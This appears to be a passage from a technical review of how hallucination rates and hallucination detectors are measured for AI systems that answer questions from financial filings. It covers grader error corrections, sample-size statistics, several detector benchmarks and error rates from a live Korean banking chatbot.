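| *FinLFQA*, correctness of numbers | GPT-4o | Correlation 0.81 |
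| *FinLFQA*, support from the evidence | GPT-4o | Correlation 0.63 |

The kappa for Martinon and colleagues uses their estimate that chance alone would produce 67% agreement. The two weakest results both come from judging whether a source supports a claim, the judgment that most hallucination rates depend on. Comparing an answer with a reference answer seems easier. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure, although the two *FinLFQA* figures come from the same grader and answers.

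Detailed criteria bring a model grader's scores closer to an expert's. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a different benchmark from Samaya AI's, found a correlation between the two of 0.20 when the model had no list of criteria and 0.63 when it had one. Human graders who used the criteria reached 0.97.

*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) cites kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 in support of its graders, but these are averages of the pairwise agreement among three experts, so they don't measure the graders' error.

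Even rule-based scoring programs have trouble with numbers. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), 58% to 61% of the FinQA answers that the scoring program accepted passed only because it converted between percentages and decimal fractions. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) found problems with signs, units and precision when grading answers to MultiHiertt, a benchmark built on financial tables. Its researchers rewrote the numerical rules to require, for example, that per-share amounts match to two decimal places and percentages to one. They then had GPT-6.1 Sol check verdicts against the original reports.

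### Correcting a rate for grader error

Once a tester knows how often a grader errs, simple algebra can correct the score. Suppose a grader catches a share s of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones. If the true hallucination rate is t, the measured rate is

m = s × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (m − f) / (s − f).

With s = 80%, f = 4% and a measured rate of 6%, the true rate is

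(0.06 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 2.6%.

Out of 1,000 answers, about 26 are hallucinated, and the grader catches 21 of them. It also flags 39 of the 974 sound answers, so about two thirds of its 60 flags are false alarms. Statisticians have corrected for this kind of error in medical tests since 1978.

When hallucinations are rare, the result depends heavily on the false alarm rate, f. If f were 3% instead of 4%, the true hallucination rate would be 3.9%, and if it were 5%, the true rate would be 1.3%. Suppose a tester estimated f from 200 answers that people had judged sound, eight of which the grader had flagged. The false alarm rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%, and the true hallucination rate anywhere from 0% to about 5%.

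Real checks are often about this small. In a study outside finance, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different pairs, so its estimated false alarm rate is based on three mistakes.

False alarms can also be much more common than 4%. *FinVerBench* (2026) had models look for planted errors in financial statements. Many models that caught most of the errors also flagged clean statements, usually because they mistook a real but harmless difference between the lines shown for an accounting error.

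The correction does not work when the grader finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that a reported rate of 0% does not indicate the true rate unless people have also labeled some of the cases.

Grader errors also distort accuracy scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A system that is right 50% of the time would score 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%. The grader makes the weak system look better than it is and the strong one look worse, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24.

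### Can OmniEval's grader separate 0.047 from 0.063?

On OmniEval's auto-generated questions, Qwen2.5-72B has a measured hallucination rate of 4.7% and DeepSeek-v2 has one of 6.3%. The set has 7,919 questions, so chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap, unless only a small part of them were scored for hallucination. Grader error could explain all of it. Suppose both models hallucinate in 3% of their answers and the grader catches 80% of these. If it also wrongly flags 2.4% of Qwen's sound answers and 4.0% of DeepSeek's, the result is the same two measured rates.

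Such a difference in false alarms is plausible because the grader is a Qwen model and may process answers written in a similar style more easily. A few dozen labeled answers are too few to detect a difference of two percentage points. If the grader's error rates were the same for both models, the ranking would be right and the true gap would be larger than the measured one. No published evidence shows whether the rates are the same, so the two scores are weak evidence that Qwen hallucinates less.

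The problem affects any correction that a tester carries over from one system to another. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), reusing a grader's error rates in this way assumes that they are the same for every system, and the correction becomes unstable when the grader is little better than chance, because s − f is then close to zero.

### Combining a few human labels with many model grades

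Another approach uses the human labels to correct the average directly. In Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, small models grade a large number of answers, people label a few hundred, and a method called prediction-powered inference combines the two:

corrected score = grader's average on the large set + (people's average − grader's average on the labeled sample).

Suppose a model grader judges 82% of 5,000 answers to be supported. On a random sample of 200 of them, it accepts 84% and people accept 78%. Subtracting this 6-point difference from 82% gives a corrected score of 76%. If the grader and the people disagreed on 20 of the 200 answers, the corrected score is uncertain by about 4.4 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give 78%, uncertain by 5.7 points either way, so the 5,000 model grades reduce the uncertainty about as much as 135 more human labels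 would.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried 25 to 400 human labels and found they needed at least 150. With 300, the intervals were 6 to 7 points wide and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. The correction can help even when the grader is poor. On one set of answers, the grader was right only 62.5% of the time, but the corrected score was 47.8%, against a true score of 45.8%. These tests date from 2023 and used general material such as Wikipedia, not financial documents.

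The precision gained by adding model grades to human labels depends on how often the grader agrees with people, and in finance it has been small. For sentences on finance, Martinon and colleagues combined 140 human labels with 3,985 model grades, which was as precise as using 156 human labels alone. On questions about information technology, adding 3,799 model grades to 141 human labels was equivalent to adding less than one human label. In a simulation, the grader had to agree with people 93% of the time for 140 human labels plus model grades to be as precise as 375 human labels. The researchers note that writing a prompt that achieves this agreement can take longer than labeling more answers.

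Lee and colleagues worked out when the error-rate correction beats simply averaging the human labels. From their formula, a grader that is equally good at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones has to be correct at least 85% of the time when the system being tested is right on half the questions, which is the most favorable case. The threshold rises to 89% for a system that is right 80% of the time and to about 96% for one that is right 95% of the time. It is also about 96% for a hallucination rate of 5%. None of seven graders met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

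Prediction-powered inference needs the labeled answers to be a random sample of the ones under test. If a team labels answers from an old version of its system and then applies the correction to a better version, the result can be biased. The error-rate correction allows the share of correct answers to change, provided that the grader's error rates stay the same.

### When graders agree with one another

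Several recent studies use three graders and report how often they agree. In Do Rosario and colleagues' test of commercial RAG products, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash all agreed on 98.9% of 11,080 gradings, so choosing a different grader from the panel would hardly change the verdicts. The verdicts could still be wrong, because all three graders compared the answers with the same reference answers and may misread an answer in the same way.

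If three graders each erred independently on 10% of answers, they would be unanimous only 73% of the time. These graders were unanimous 98.9% of the time, so either they are almost always right or they tend to be wrong together. The first is more likely in this test because the questions ask for short, unambiguous facts. The result doesn't carry over to a question about why a company's margin fell.

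Comparing two graders doesn't reveal the errors they share. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, DeepSeek and Claude agreed on 91.6% of 3,000 answers, but the published figures imply that the human labeler rejected about 5% to 6% of those shared verdicts. DeepSeek was wrong on 8.6% of all answers, so Claude must have made the same error in more than half of those cases. When the two graders disagreed, DeepSeek tended to be stricter than the labeler and Claude more lenient.

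A panel of graders is still useful against favoritism. In one run by Do Rosario and colleagues, one grader hit a usage limit and missed 815 gradings. Filling in the missing votes changed 12 verdicts, 10 of them in favor of the product made by the researchers' own company. The team also reports that leaving out the GPT grader would not change the ranking.

Jiang and colleagues chose the weights for their three graders by trying combinations in steps of 0.02 and keeping the one that best matched human labels, which reached 89% to 90% agreement. That figure is a little higher than it would be on new answers, because they chose the weights and measured agreement on the same labels.

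### How much the sample size matters

Suppose people grade every answer perfectly and a system gets 80% of 150 questions right. Another 150 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. For a share p of n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 6.4 percentage points.

The system's accuracy on such questions is therefore probably between 74% and 86%. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions, so 600 questions would reduce it to 3.2 points and 2,400 would reduce it to 1.6.

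The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a system makes no false claims in 150 answers, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The formula also treats the questions as independent. If a parser garbles one annual report, every question about that report may fail, which makes the real margin wider than the formula's.

Repeating a question doesn't replace asking new ones. When calculating their margins of error, do Rosario and colleagues kept the three answers to each question together. They used a bootstrap, which draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the confidence interval.

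### Comparing two systems on the same questions

In an invented comparison, system A gets 120 of 150 questions right (80%) and system B gets 129 (86%). If each had answered a different set of questions, the margin on the 6-point gap would be about 8.5 points, and the gap could easily be chance. When both answer the same questions, a paired comparison ignores the questions on which they both succeed or both fail. Only the others are informative:

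| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 117 | 3 |
| A wrong | 12 | 18 |

The systems differ on 15 questions, and B wins 12 of them. If they were equally good, each would have an even chance of winning any of the 15, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that B is better. If the totals were the same but the systems differed on 39 questions, with B winning 24 and A winning 15, the same 6-point gap would be weak evidence, because equally good systems would produce a split at least that lopsided about 20% of the time.

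The totals alone can sometimes show that a difference is not statistically significant. On the open FinanceBench questions, GPT-5-mini got only three more right with the evidence pages than with search. Even if the runs differed on only those three questions, a 3-to-0 split in either direction would occur by chance 25% of the time.

A paired comparison can detect a difference between two products even when the intervals for their separate scores overlap, as they do in do Rosario and colleagues' results. With four points off for a wrong answer, the interval for OpenAI's product runs from 0.816 to 0.903, and the one for Google's from 0.730 to 0.853. The interval for the paired difference runs from 0.015 to 0.125, which excludes zero.

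The team still did not call this difference significant, because it had made six comparisons. With that many, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is well above 5%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.83%. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the products were equally good, was 0.84%, just above the new threshold. A team that tries 20 configurations and reports only the best one faces the same problem on a larger scale.

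A paired test doesn't correct for grader errors, so if a grader favors one system's style, the favoritism will look like a real difference between the systems. People can check for this by grading only the questions on which the two systems got different verdicts, which in the first example is 15 questions instead of 150. This check misses cases in which the grader gave both systems the same verdict and was wrong about one of them, so it helps to also grade a random sample of the other 135.

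## How well do automatic detectors catch hallucinations in financial answers?

Hallucination detectors are meant to stop individual wrong answers before anyone reads them, when a bank has no reference answer and no time for a person to check. A detector normally receives the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and returns a label or a score. Published F1 scores on financial material range from about 0.65 to 0.95, but they depend heavily on where the wrong answers in the test came from.

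### What a detector does

Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *FinReflectKG*, compared six kinds of detector on the same answers:

- **Model judge:** a large language model reads the text, question and answer and rates the support from 1 to 5.
- **Fine-tuned judge:** a smaller language model, here Lynx-8B, has had special training to return a pass or a fail.
- **Entailment model:** a small model estimates whether the answer follows from the text, contradicts it or does neither.
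- **Trained classifier:** a model from the company Vectara gives each answer a consistency score from 0 to 1.
- **Span detector:** a model called LettuceDetect marks the words in the answer that the text does not support.
- **Embedding similarity:** a program compares the answer's vector with the vector of each line of text and takes, for example, the highest similarity.

Some detectors don't need the retrieved passages. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. The detector in *Confidently Wrong* uses the answering model's internal activations, so only someone who runs the model can use it.

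Most detectors return a score, so a tester has to choose the threshold at which an answer counts as hallucinated. A stricter threshold raises recall (here the share of hallucinated answers that get flagged) and usually lowers precision (the share of flags that are right). F1 combines the two, but it can be misleading. If half the answers in a test are hallucinated, a detector that flags every answer has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.70 on that test is therefore only slightly better than the score from flagging everything.

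The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem. With TP for hallucinations that the detector flags, TN for sound answers that it passes, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect detector gets 1, and one that gives every answer the same label gets 0.

### Planting errors in sound answers

Testing a detector takes many wrong answers, and current models produce too few on their own. When GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the questions in *K-FinHallu* freely, only 35 of 808 replies had a fault other than a refusal error. Testers therefore usually have a language model write the wrong answers, often by inserting an error into a correct one, which also lets them choose the kind of error.

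Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, built a large English test of this sort at Goldman Sachs. They took passages of roughly 500 tokens from 10-Ks, 8-Ks, mutual fund summaries and the proxy statements that companies send to shareholders before a vote, all filed with the SEC. Llama 3.3-70B wrote sound and hallucinated answers to questions about the passages, and human experts validated a subset. The team then added real text from filings around each passage to make contexts of 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. The question and answer stay the same, so a change in a detector's score must come from the added text.

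In PHANTOM's tests, detection got worse as the text got longer, and models without special training did badly on long text. Fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM's data helped a great deal. A post on an accounting software blog, *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)* (Thrift, 2026), gives second-hand F1 scores for the short passages. Llama 3.3-70B reached 0.916, but it also wrote the test answers, which probably inflated its score. Qwen3-30B reached 0.882 with reasoning and 0.848 without, and Qwen2.5-7B did little better than guessing.

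### Wrong answers that are twice as long

The November 2026 study *Beyond Binary Detection* looked for features that separate PHANTOM's hallucinated answers from its sound ones before any detector is applied. Across 15,443 pairs, the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the sound ones 35.0. Every hallucinated answer had at least 28 words, while half of the sound ones had 25 or fewer. The published quartiles imply that flagging every answer longer than 55 words would be right about 75% of the time, without reading the filing.

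The likely reason is that many of the sound answers are short extracts, some of them a single word, while Llama wrote its false answers as full explanations. A model trained on PHANTOM could easily learn to rely on length, and this may explain part of the gain from fine-tuning, though the study does not show that any particular detector does so. Relying on length would stop working in a bank's system whose right and wrong answers are equally long.

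Overlap with the source also partly predicts whether an answer is labelled as hallucinated. In the median hallucinated answer, 34% of the three-word sequences also occur in the source text, compared with 55% in the median sound answer. A cut-off on overlap would still be a poor detector, because some sound answers copy the filing almost word for word while others paraphrase it loosely. A quarter of the sound answers share 15% or less of their three-word sequences with the source, a lower share than in most hallucinated answers.

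### Which errors a detector misses

The same study then planted nine kinds of error in answers to 454 PHANTOM questions, which gave 4,086 answers. A separate check confirmed that 3,654 of them contained a hallucination. All 454 attempts to plant an unsupported inference succeeded, but a third of the attempts to imitate PHANTOM's own hallucinations produced answers with no error.

A detector based on a language model then judged the answers. It was right 80.2% of the time on whether an answer was hallucinated, but it named the kind of error correctly only 44.7% of the time. Its misses varied widely:

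| Planted error | Confirmed cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or wrong regulatory requirement | 452 | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 400 | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 441 | 11.1% |
| Wrong company, person or other name | 357 | 17.6% |
| Reasoning hallucination | 453 | 23.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 454 | 26.4% |
| Drift from the instructions | 396 | 28.5% |
| Reasoning error | 400 | 38.2% |
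| Imitation of PHANTOM's own hallucinations | 301 | 46.8% |

The detector scored low at naming the type of error partly because it rarely or never used two of the labels. It did not use the label for drift from instructions at all, and it used the one for reasoning hallucinations only twice, both times wrongly. The researchers suspect that its prompt did not list these labels. The two types make up 23% of the confirmed cases, so missing them all limited its score to about 77% at most.

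The detector caught small edits more often than large rewrites. It can match a sentence with a swapped number to the original in the filing, but a long, plausible explanation has no single line to compare with. The length of the source text made little difference, with miss rates between 19% and 24% in every length group. This seems to conflict with PHANTOM's main finding, but the comparison covers only hallucinated answers. Longer text may instead cause detectors to miss the evidence for correct answers and wrongly flag them.

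The researchers then wrote a better prompt, which first asks whether the answer is hallucinated and then asks for the kind of error. Accuracy on the yes-or-no question rose from 80.2% to 95.6%, and on the kind of error to 56.1%. However, the new prompt tells the model to compare the answer with the question, the source text and the correct answer. A live system has no correct answer to supply, so the 95.6% applies to grading against a known answer and doesn't show how well a detector would perform in use. Having the correct answer probably helps a lot, since *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of altered financial texts, found that models spot the alterations much better when they can also see the original.

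The test also has no separate sample of sound answers. The roughly 431 answers counted as sound are failed attempts to plant an error, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on ordinary answers. Since 89% of the cases are hallucinations, a detector that flagged everything would score 89%. The first detector falls well short of that baseline at 80.2%, while the improved one beats it by about six points.

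### Korean conversations with planted errors

*K-FinHallu*, from the university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, is a fairer test because half of its 808 cases are sound. Its documents come from South Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency. GPT-4o wrote both the customer's and the assistant's turns in 202 conversations of four to eight turns, and each reply came with ten retrieved passages. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then planted errors by changing as few words as possible, and people reviewed every test conversation and every planted error.

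The benchmark has five kinds of error. In the food company example, they would look like this:

| Error | How the test creates it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Changes a number, term or qualifier | "Revenue grew 25%" instead of 20% |
| Unverifiable | Adds a detail or opinion that no passage supports | "…helped by a new distributor" |
| Irrelevant | Answers a slightly different question | Gives revenue for fiscal 2024 |
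| False acceptance | Keeps the answer but swaps in passages without the evidence | "Revenue grew 20%", with no revenue figures in the passages |
| False refusal | Keeps the passages but replaces the answer | "I can't find this information" |

The detector receives the conversation so far, the latest question, the ten passages and the reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at telling sound replies from hallucinated ones:

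| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.883 | 0.839 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5 | 0.877 | 0.775 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 0.691 | 0.780 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.520 | 0.958 | 0.674 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B have the same F1, but GPT-4o raises many more false alarms and Qwen misses more errors. Llama 3.1-8B flags almost every reply, and its F1 is barely above the 0.67 that flagging all of them would give.

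A bank cannot expect Gemini to keep its 88% precision in use, because hallucinations should be much rarer there than in the test, where about half the replies were hallucinated. When hallucinations are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags, as with the model grader in the previous section. The published figures imply that Gemini flagged about 11% of the replies without hallucinations. If 5% of replies were hallucinated and Gemini's error rates stayed the same, only 28% of its flags would be right and its F1 would be 0.42.

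Refusals were the hardest replies to judge. In a second task, the detectors sorted replies into sound answers, hallucinations, correct refusals and false refusals. GPT-5 recognized 47 of the 52 false refusals but only 18 of the 52 correct ones, while Llama 3.3-70B recognized 49 of the correct refusals and none of the false ones. GPT-5 tended to treat refusals as false, and Llama tended to treat them as correct. Judging a refusal requires reading all ten passages to make sure the answer is absent, whereas a single supporting sentence is enough to confirm an answer.

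The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,624 automatically generated cases from other Korean institutions' documents. It learned to explain briefly whether the passages contain the evidence and whether the reply fits before classifying each case. It classified 89.6% of the test cases correctly, compared with 85.5% for GPT-5 and 68.8% for the same model before training. When trained without the explanations, it reached 82.2%. The version trained with explanations was 75% accurate on refusals, which was the best of any model but still its weakest category.

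The small model had an advantage over GPT-5 because the same method planted the errors in its training data and in the test. It may have learned patterns specific to that method as well as how to check an answer. The results for the two models that planted the errors suggest that such patterns matter. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant replies written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini. GPT-4o tended to wander off topic, while Gemini picked a nearby fact from the same document. For example, a customer asks when the regulator will start monitoring preparations for a new valuation rule on money market funds, and the reply gives the date the rule takes effect. Real systems make this kind of mistake too, and a benchmark with only GPT-4o's errors would have made GPT-5 look considerably better.

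### Errors that models made on their own

Testers can avoid the quirks of planted errors by collecting wrong answers that a model produced on its own. Kumar and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write questions and answers about pages from the fiscal 2024 10-Ks of large US companies. They kept only pages where an automatic filter had found at least one doubtful answer, and people then labeled the answers. Of the final 755 answers, 242 were labeled as hallucinated. The annotators were strict, rejecting an answer that left out "million" where the filing stated it. Each answer had one annotator, usually an AI engineer rather than a finance specialist.

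The study mainly tested how detectors cope with extra, unreliable data. Some RAG systems store facts from documents in a knowledge graph as triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Procter & Gamble, guides on, 4% for fiscal 2024". In this study, a language model extracted the triplets from the filings, and nobody checked them. Each detector judged every answer twice, once with the filing page alone and once with the page and its triplets.

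| Detector | F1, page only | F1, with triplets | MCC, page only | MCC, with triplets | Fall in MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B as judge | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
| Vectara classifier | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| Lynx-8B | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 | 51% |
| LettuceDetect | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
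| Entailment model | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 34% |
| Qwen embeddings | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |
| Stella embeddings | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 13% |

The F1 scores barely change with the triplets, but they are a poor measure of how well the detectors catch hallucinations. They appear to be calculated with sound answers as the positive class, and 68% of the answers are sound. A detector that called every answer sound would therefore get an F1 of 0.81, and most of the detectors score about that with the triplets. The entailment model recognized 13 of the 242 hallucinated answers without the triplets and 4 with them, while its F1 went from 0.809 to 0.808.

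Triplets changed Qwen's verdict on 113 answers, correcting 20 and making 93 wrong. When a triplet and the page disagreed, the judges tended to follow the triplet. Most often the triplet had the wrong period, the same error that makes the year in a question troublesome. The embedding methods' scores fell the least, but they were already low, and these methods score highest with triplets mainly because the better detectors fell so far. All the scores are somewhat too high because Kumar and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on the same answers they used to score it.

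Outside finance, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on RAG answers with naturally occurring errors, and none reached an F1 of 0.7. On its own benchmark, F1 fell by 0.09 to 0.23 once the source text passed 5,000 characters. That isn't long for finance, since five passages of 512 tokens come to about 10,000 characters.

*FAITH* (2025) collects models' natural errors about tables without human labeling. It hides a number in the text of an S&P 500 company's annual report and has a model restore it from the report's tables. The original number is the reference answer, so a tester can make thousands of cases from new filings or a bank's own documents. The method measures how often models misread tables and doesn't score detectors, but the wrong numbers it collects would be useful for testing detectors.

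### Claim by claim, and the near misses

A verdict on a whole answer can overlook one wrong figure among several right ones. Guo and colleagues check each claim separately, using a method that suits its type. Their system compares a stated figure with the matching table cell, including its unit, period and company, and recalculates ratios with the formula templates described earlier. For the final verdict, it uses an 8-billion-parameter model that they trained on 3,200 examples labeled by GPT-4o.

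They tested it on 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, whose claims three finance experts had labeled:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| Vectara classifier | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| FActScore (splits answers into facts and treats all types alike) | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o, which labeled the training data | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |

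Part of the lead held by Guo and colleagues' detector comes from having more training data. The Vectara classifier rose to 81.7% after calibration on 500 financial examples. Guo and colleagues estimate that their lead over the adapted detectors would shrink from 10–12 points to 5–8 if those detectors had as many examples, but they did not test this. Their detector also does somewhat worse on answers from other models, with an F1 of 88.0% for Llama 3 70B and 87.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a bank that changes its answering model should test its detector again.

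Wrong numbers are harder to detect when they are close to the right ones. In 50 claims with false figures within 5% of the true value, recall fell to 71.4%. With so few claims, the margin of error is about 12 points, but a drop is plausible because the model that matches claims to evidence compares wording, and "revenue of $470 million" looks almost the same as "revenue of $480 million". *Beyond Binary Detection* found wrong numbers easy to catch, but it measured edits by how many words changed, not by how far the new figure was from the old one.

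A stricter numerical tolerance caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false alarm rate from 6.1% to 14.4%. Restated figures already cause 31% of the false alarms, because the evidence then contains two correct values for the same item. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number where a small error would matter, which includes most numbers in financial reporting.

### A check that uses no model

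Tesseract Academy tested a much simpler detector, a program that looks for an answer's figure in the filing without calling a language model or using the reference answer. The test was almost free because it used the human labels that Islam and colleagues published with FinanceBench. Of the 2,400 labeled answers, 1,617 give a figure, and people had marked 31.2% of these as incorrect.

| What the program flags | Share of answers flagged | Flags that were right | Wrong answers caught |
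|---|---|---|---|
| Figures missing from the evidence page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| Figures missing from the whole filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| Figures missing from the evidence page that simple arithmetic can't produce either | 0.6% | 22.2% | 0.4% |
| Written calculations that don't add up | 1.4% | 90.9% | 4.0% |

The first two rows differ because wrong figures can match unrelated numbers by coincidence. The evidence page holds a median of 69 distinct numbers and a whole filing 1,270, so a wrong figure will almost always match something in the filing. A vendor's assurance that every number in an answer appears in the source document is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is correct, unless the vendor also says how much text the program searched.

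The check on the evidence page flagged 638 answers, of which about 348 were correct. Many of these gave a calculated figure, such as a ratio, that the page doesn't state. Tesseract Academy tried clearing answers whose figure could be calculated from the cited numbers with simple arithmetic, but this cleared 629 of the 638. Coincidental matches are probably the reason again. A page with 69 numbers has 2,346 pairs, and each pair gives a sum, a difference and two ratios, so simple arithmetic can produce almost any figure. Guo and colleagues avoid this by identifying the formula first and then looking for its inputs.

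If the system withheld every flagged answer, it would still give 60.5% of all its answers, and accuracy would rise from 68.8% to 78.0%. But it would also withhold almost a third of the correct answers, so the check is better suited to selecting answers for human review. The test for faulty arithmetic is a better candidate for blocking answers outright because it was right 20 times out of 22, but arithmetic errors are rare.

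These results probably overstate how well the page check would work in practice. The "evidence page" is the one that FinanceBench's annotators marked as containing the answer. A live system has no marked page, so it would have to search the retrieved passages or the page that the system cites. If the system retrieved last year's report, an answer that used the wrong figure from it would pass. Even with the right page marked, the check would pass the −2,874 that a model took from the wrong column of Bank of America's filing. Tesseract Academy recommends limiting the check to the retrieved passages, but it tested only the marked pages and whole filings, so the share of errors that a bank would catch this way is still unknown.

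## Do test scores predict errors in real use?

Financial firms rarely publish the errors their live systems make, so there is little evidence on this question. *K-FinHallu* provides some. It introduces a benchmark for detectors and also analyzes answers from a working Korean financial chatbot.

### Errors in a Korean chatbot

During an internal field test of the chatbot, human assessors read 2,265 answers and flagged 960 (42%) as errors. This was a broad category. It covered made-up content, but also poor responses to users who tried to trick the system, answers that needed trimming and answers from outdated documents. Finance experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and judged 224 of them (51.6%) to be hallucinations. Applying this share to all the flagged answers gives

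960 × 224/434 ≈ 495 hallucinated answers, and 495/2,265 = 21.9%.

The calculation assumes that the 434 examined answers are typical of the 960 flagged. If the experts picked them at random, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. The researchers don't explain how the answers were chosen, and if the experts started with the most suspicious ones, the estimated rate is too high. The rate would be 9.9% if none of the other 526 flagged answers were hallucinated and 33.1% if all of them were.

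The calculation also assumes that the 1,305 unflagged answers contain no hallucinations. This is unlikely, because an unsupported detail can look normal until someone compares it with the passages. If 5% of the unflagged answers were hallucinated, the overall rate would rise to 24.7%.

Wrongly declining to answer counts as a hallucination in this study. Leaving out these false refusals lowers the estimate to 20.8%.

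### A different mix of errors

The same researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the benchmark's questions freely, which allows a comparison between the live chatbot and two models in a laboratory test:

| Kind of error | Live chatbot (224 errors) | GPT-4o (214 errors) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (68 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the passages or the conversation | 20% | 4% | 15% |
| Adds something the passages don't support | 37% | 2% | 13% |
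| Doesn't answer the question asked | 9% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Declines although the passages have the answer | 5% | 87% | 4% |
| Answers although the passages lack the evidence | 29% | 7% | 65% |

Neither model's mix of errors resembles the chatbot's, and the errors the researchers planted to test detectors have yet another mix. Contradictions are the most common planted type, false refusals make up 13%, and the published counts imply that only about 6% are answers without evidence.

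The mix of errors matters because detectors catch some kinds more easily than others. In the study that planted nine kinds of error in answers about US filings, the detector missed 7% of the wrong numbers but 26% of the unsupported inferences. Of the chatbot's 224 hallucinations, 22 were wrong numbers and 73 were invented details. A detector that catches most altered numbers could therefore catch a much smaller share of all the errors in a service like this chatbot.

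The first three kinds of error in the table were also more frequent in the field, affecting about 14% to 15% of the chatbot's answers, compared with 3.5% of GPT-4o's and 5.2% of Gemini's in the laboratory. The laboratory test had no live search and used a model rather than people to judge the answers. The researchers don't name the chatbot's model, so the gap may also partly reflect a weaker model.

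### Detector precision at real error rates

A detector's precision falls when hallucinations are rarer than in the *K-FinHallu* test, because it has fewer errors to catch and more sound answers to flag by mistake. The Korean field data show how far it might fall in a real service. At a rate of 21.9%, 1,000 answers would include 219 hallucinated ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch 184 of them and wrongly flag 87 of the 781 sound answers, so 68% of its flags would be right. The same calculation for other detectors and rates gives:

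| Detector | Precision in the test (50% hallucinated) | At 21.9% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 68% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 73% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 52% | 23% | 11% |

These figures hold only if each detector catches the same share of wrong answers, and flags the same share of correct ones, in real use as in the test. That is doubtful because the mix of errors is different in real use.

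### Twenty-four analysts and 27 reported misses

Guo and colleagues tried FinGround, their system for checking and rewriting claims, with 24 equity research and compliance analysts at one firm. Over four weeks, the analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 annual and quarterly reports. The analysts reported 27 errors that the system had missed.

The published miss rate is 3.8% "across 1,847 queries", but 27 misses are only 1.5% of 1,847. A rate of 3.8% needs a denominator of about 710, which Guo and colleagues don't give. The best match is the number of answers that FinGround partly rewrote. It does this for about 38% of questions, which would be 702 in the pilot, and 27/702 = 3.8%. If so, the rate roughly compares the errors that the system missed with those it caught, and is not the share of answers that reached analysts with an error.

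Both percentages are probably too low, because analysts can only report errors they notice. On a test set where experts labeled every claim, FinGround missed 9.8% of the hallucinated ones. If it missed the same share in the pilot, and each of the 702 rewritten answers contained one real error, it missed about 76 errors, and the analysts noticed roughly a third of them.

About 15 of the 27 reported misses involved calculated figures, which Guo and colleagues consider the hardest errors for people to catch. FinGround had caught every error in a laboratory set of 200 calculated claims, but in the pilot the search often did not return the inputs for the calculation. The laboratory test could not detect this problem because it supplied evidence with each answer.

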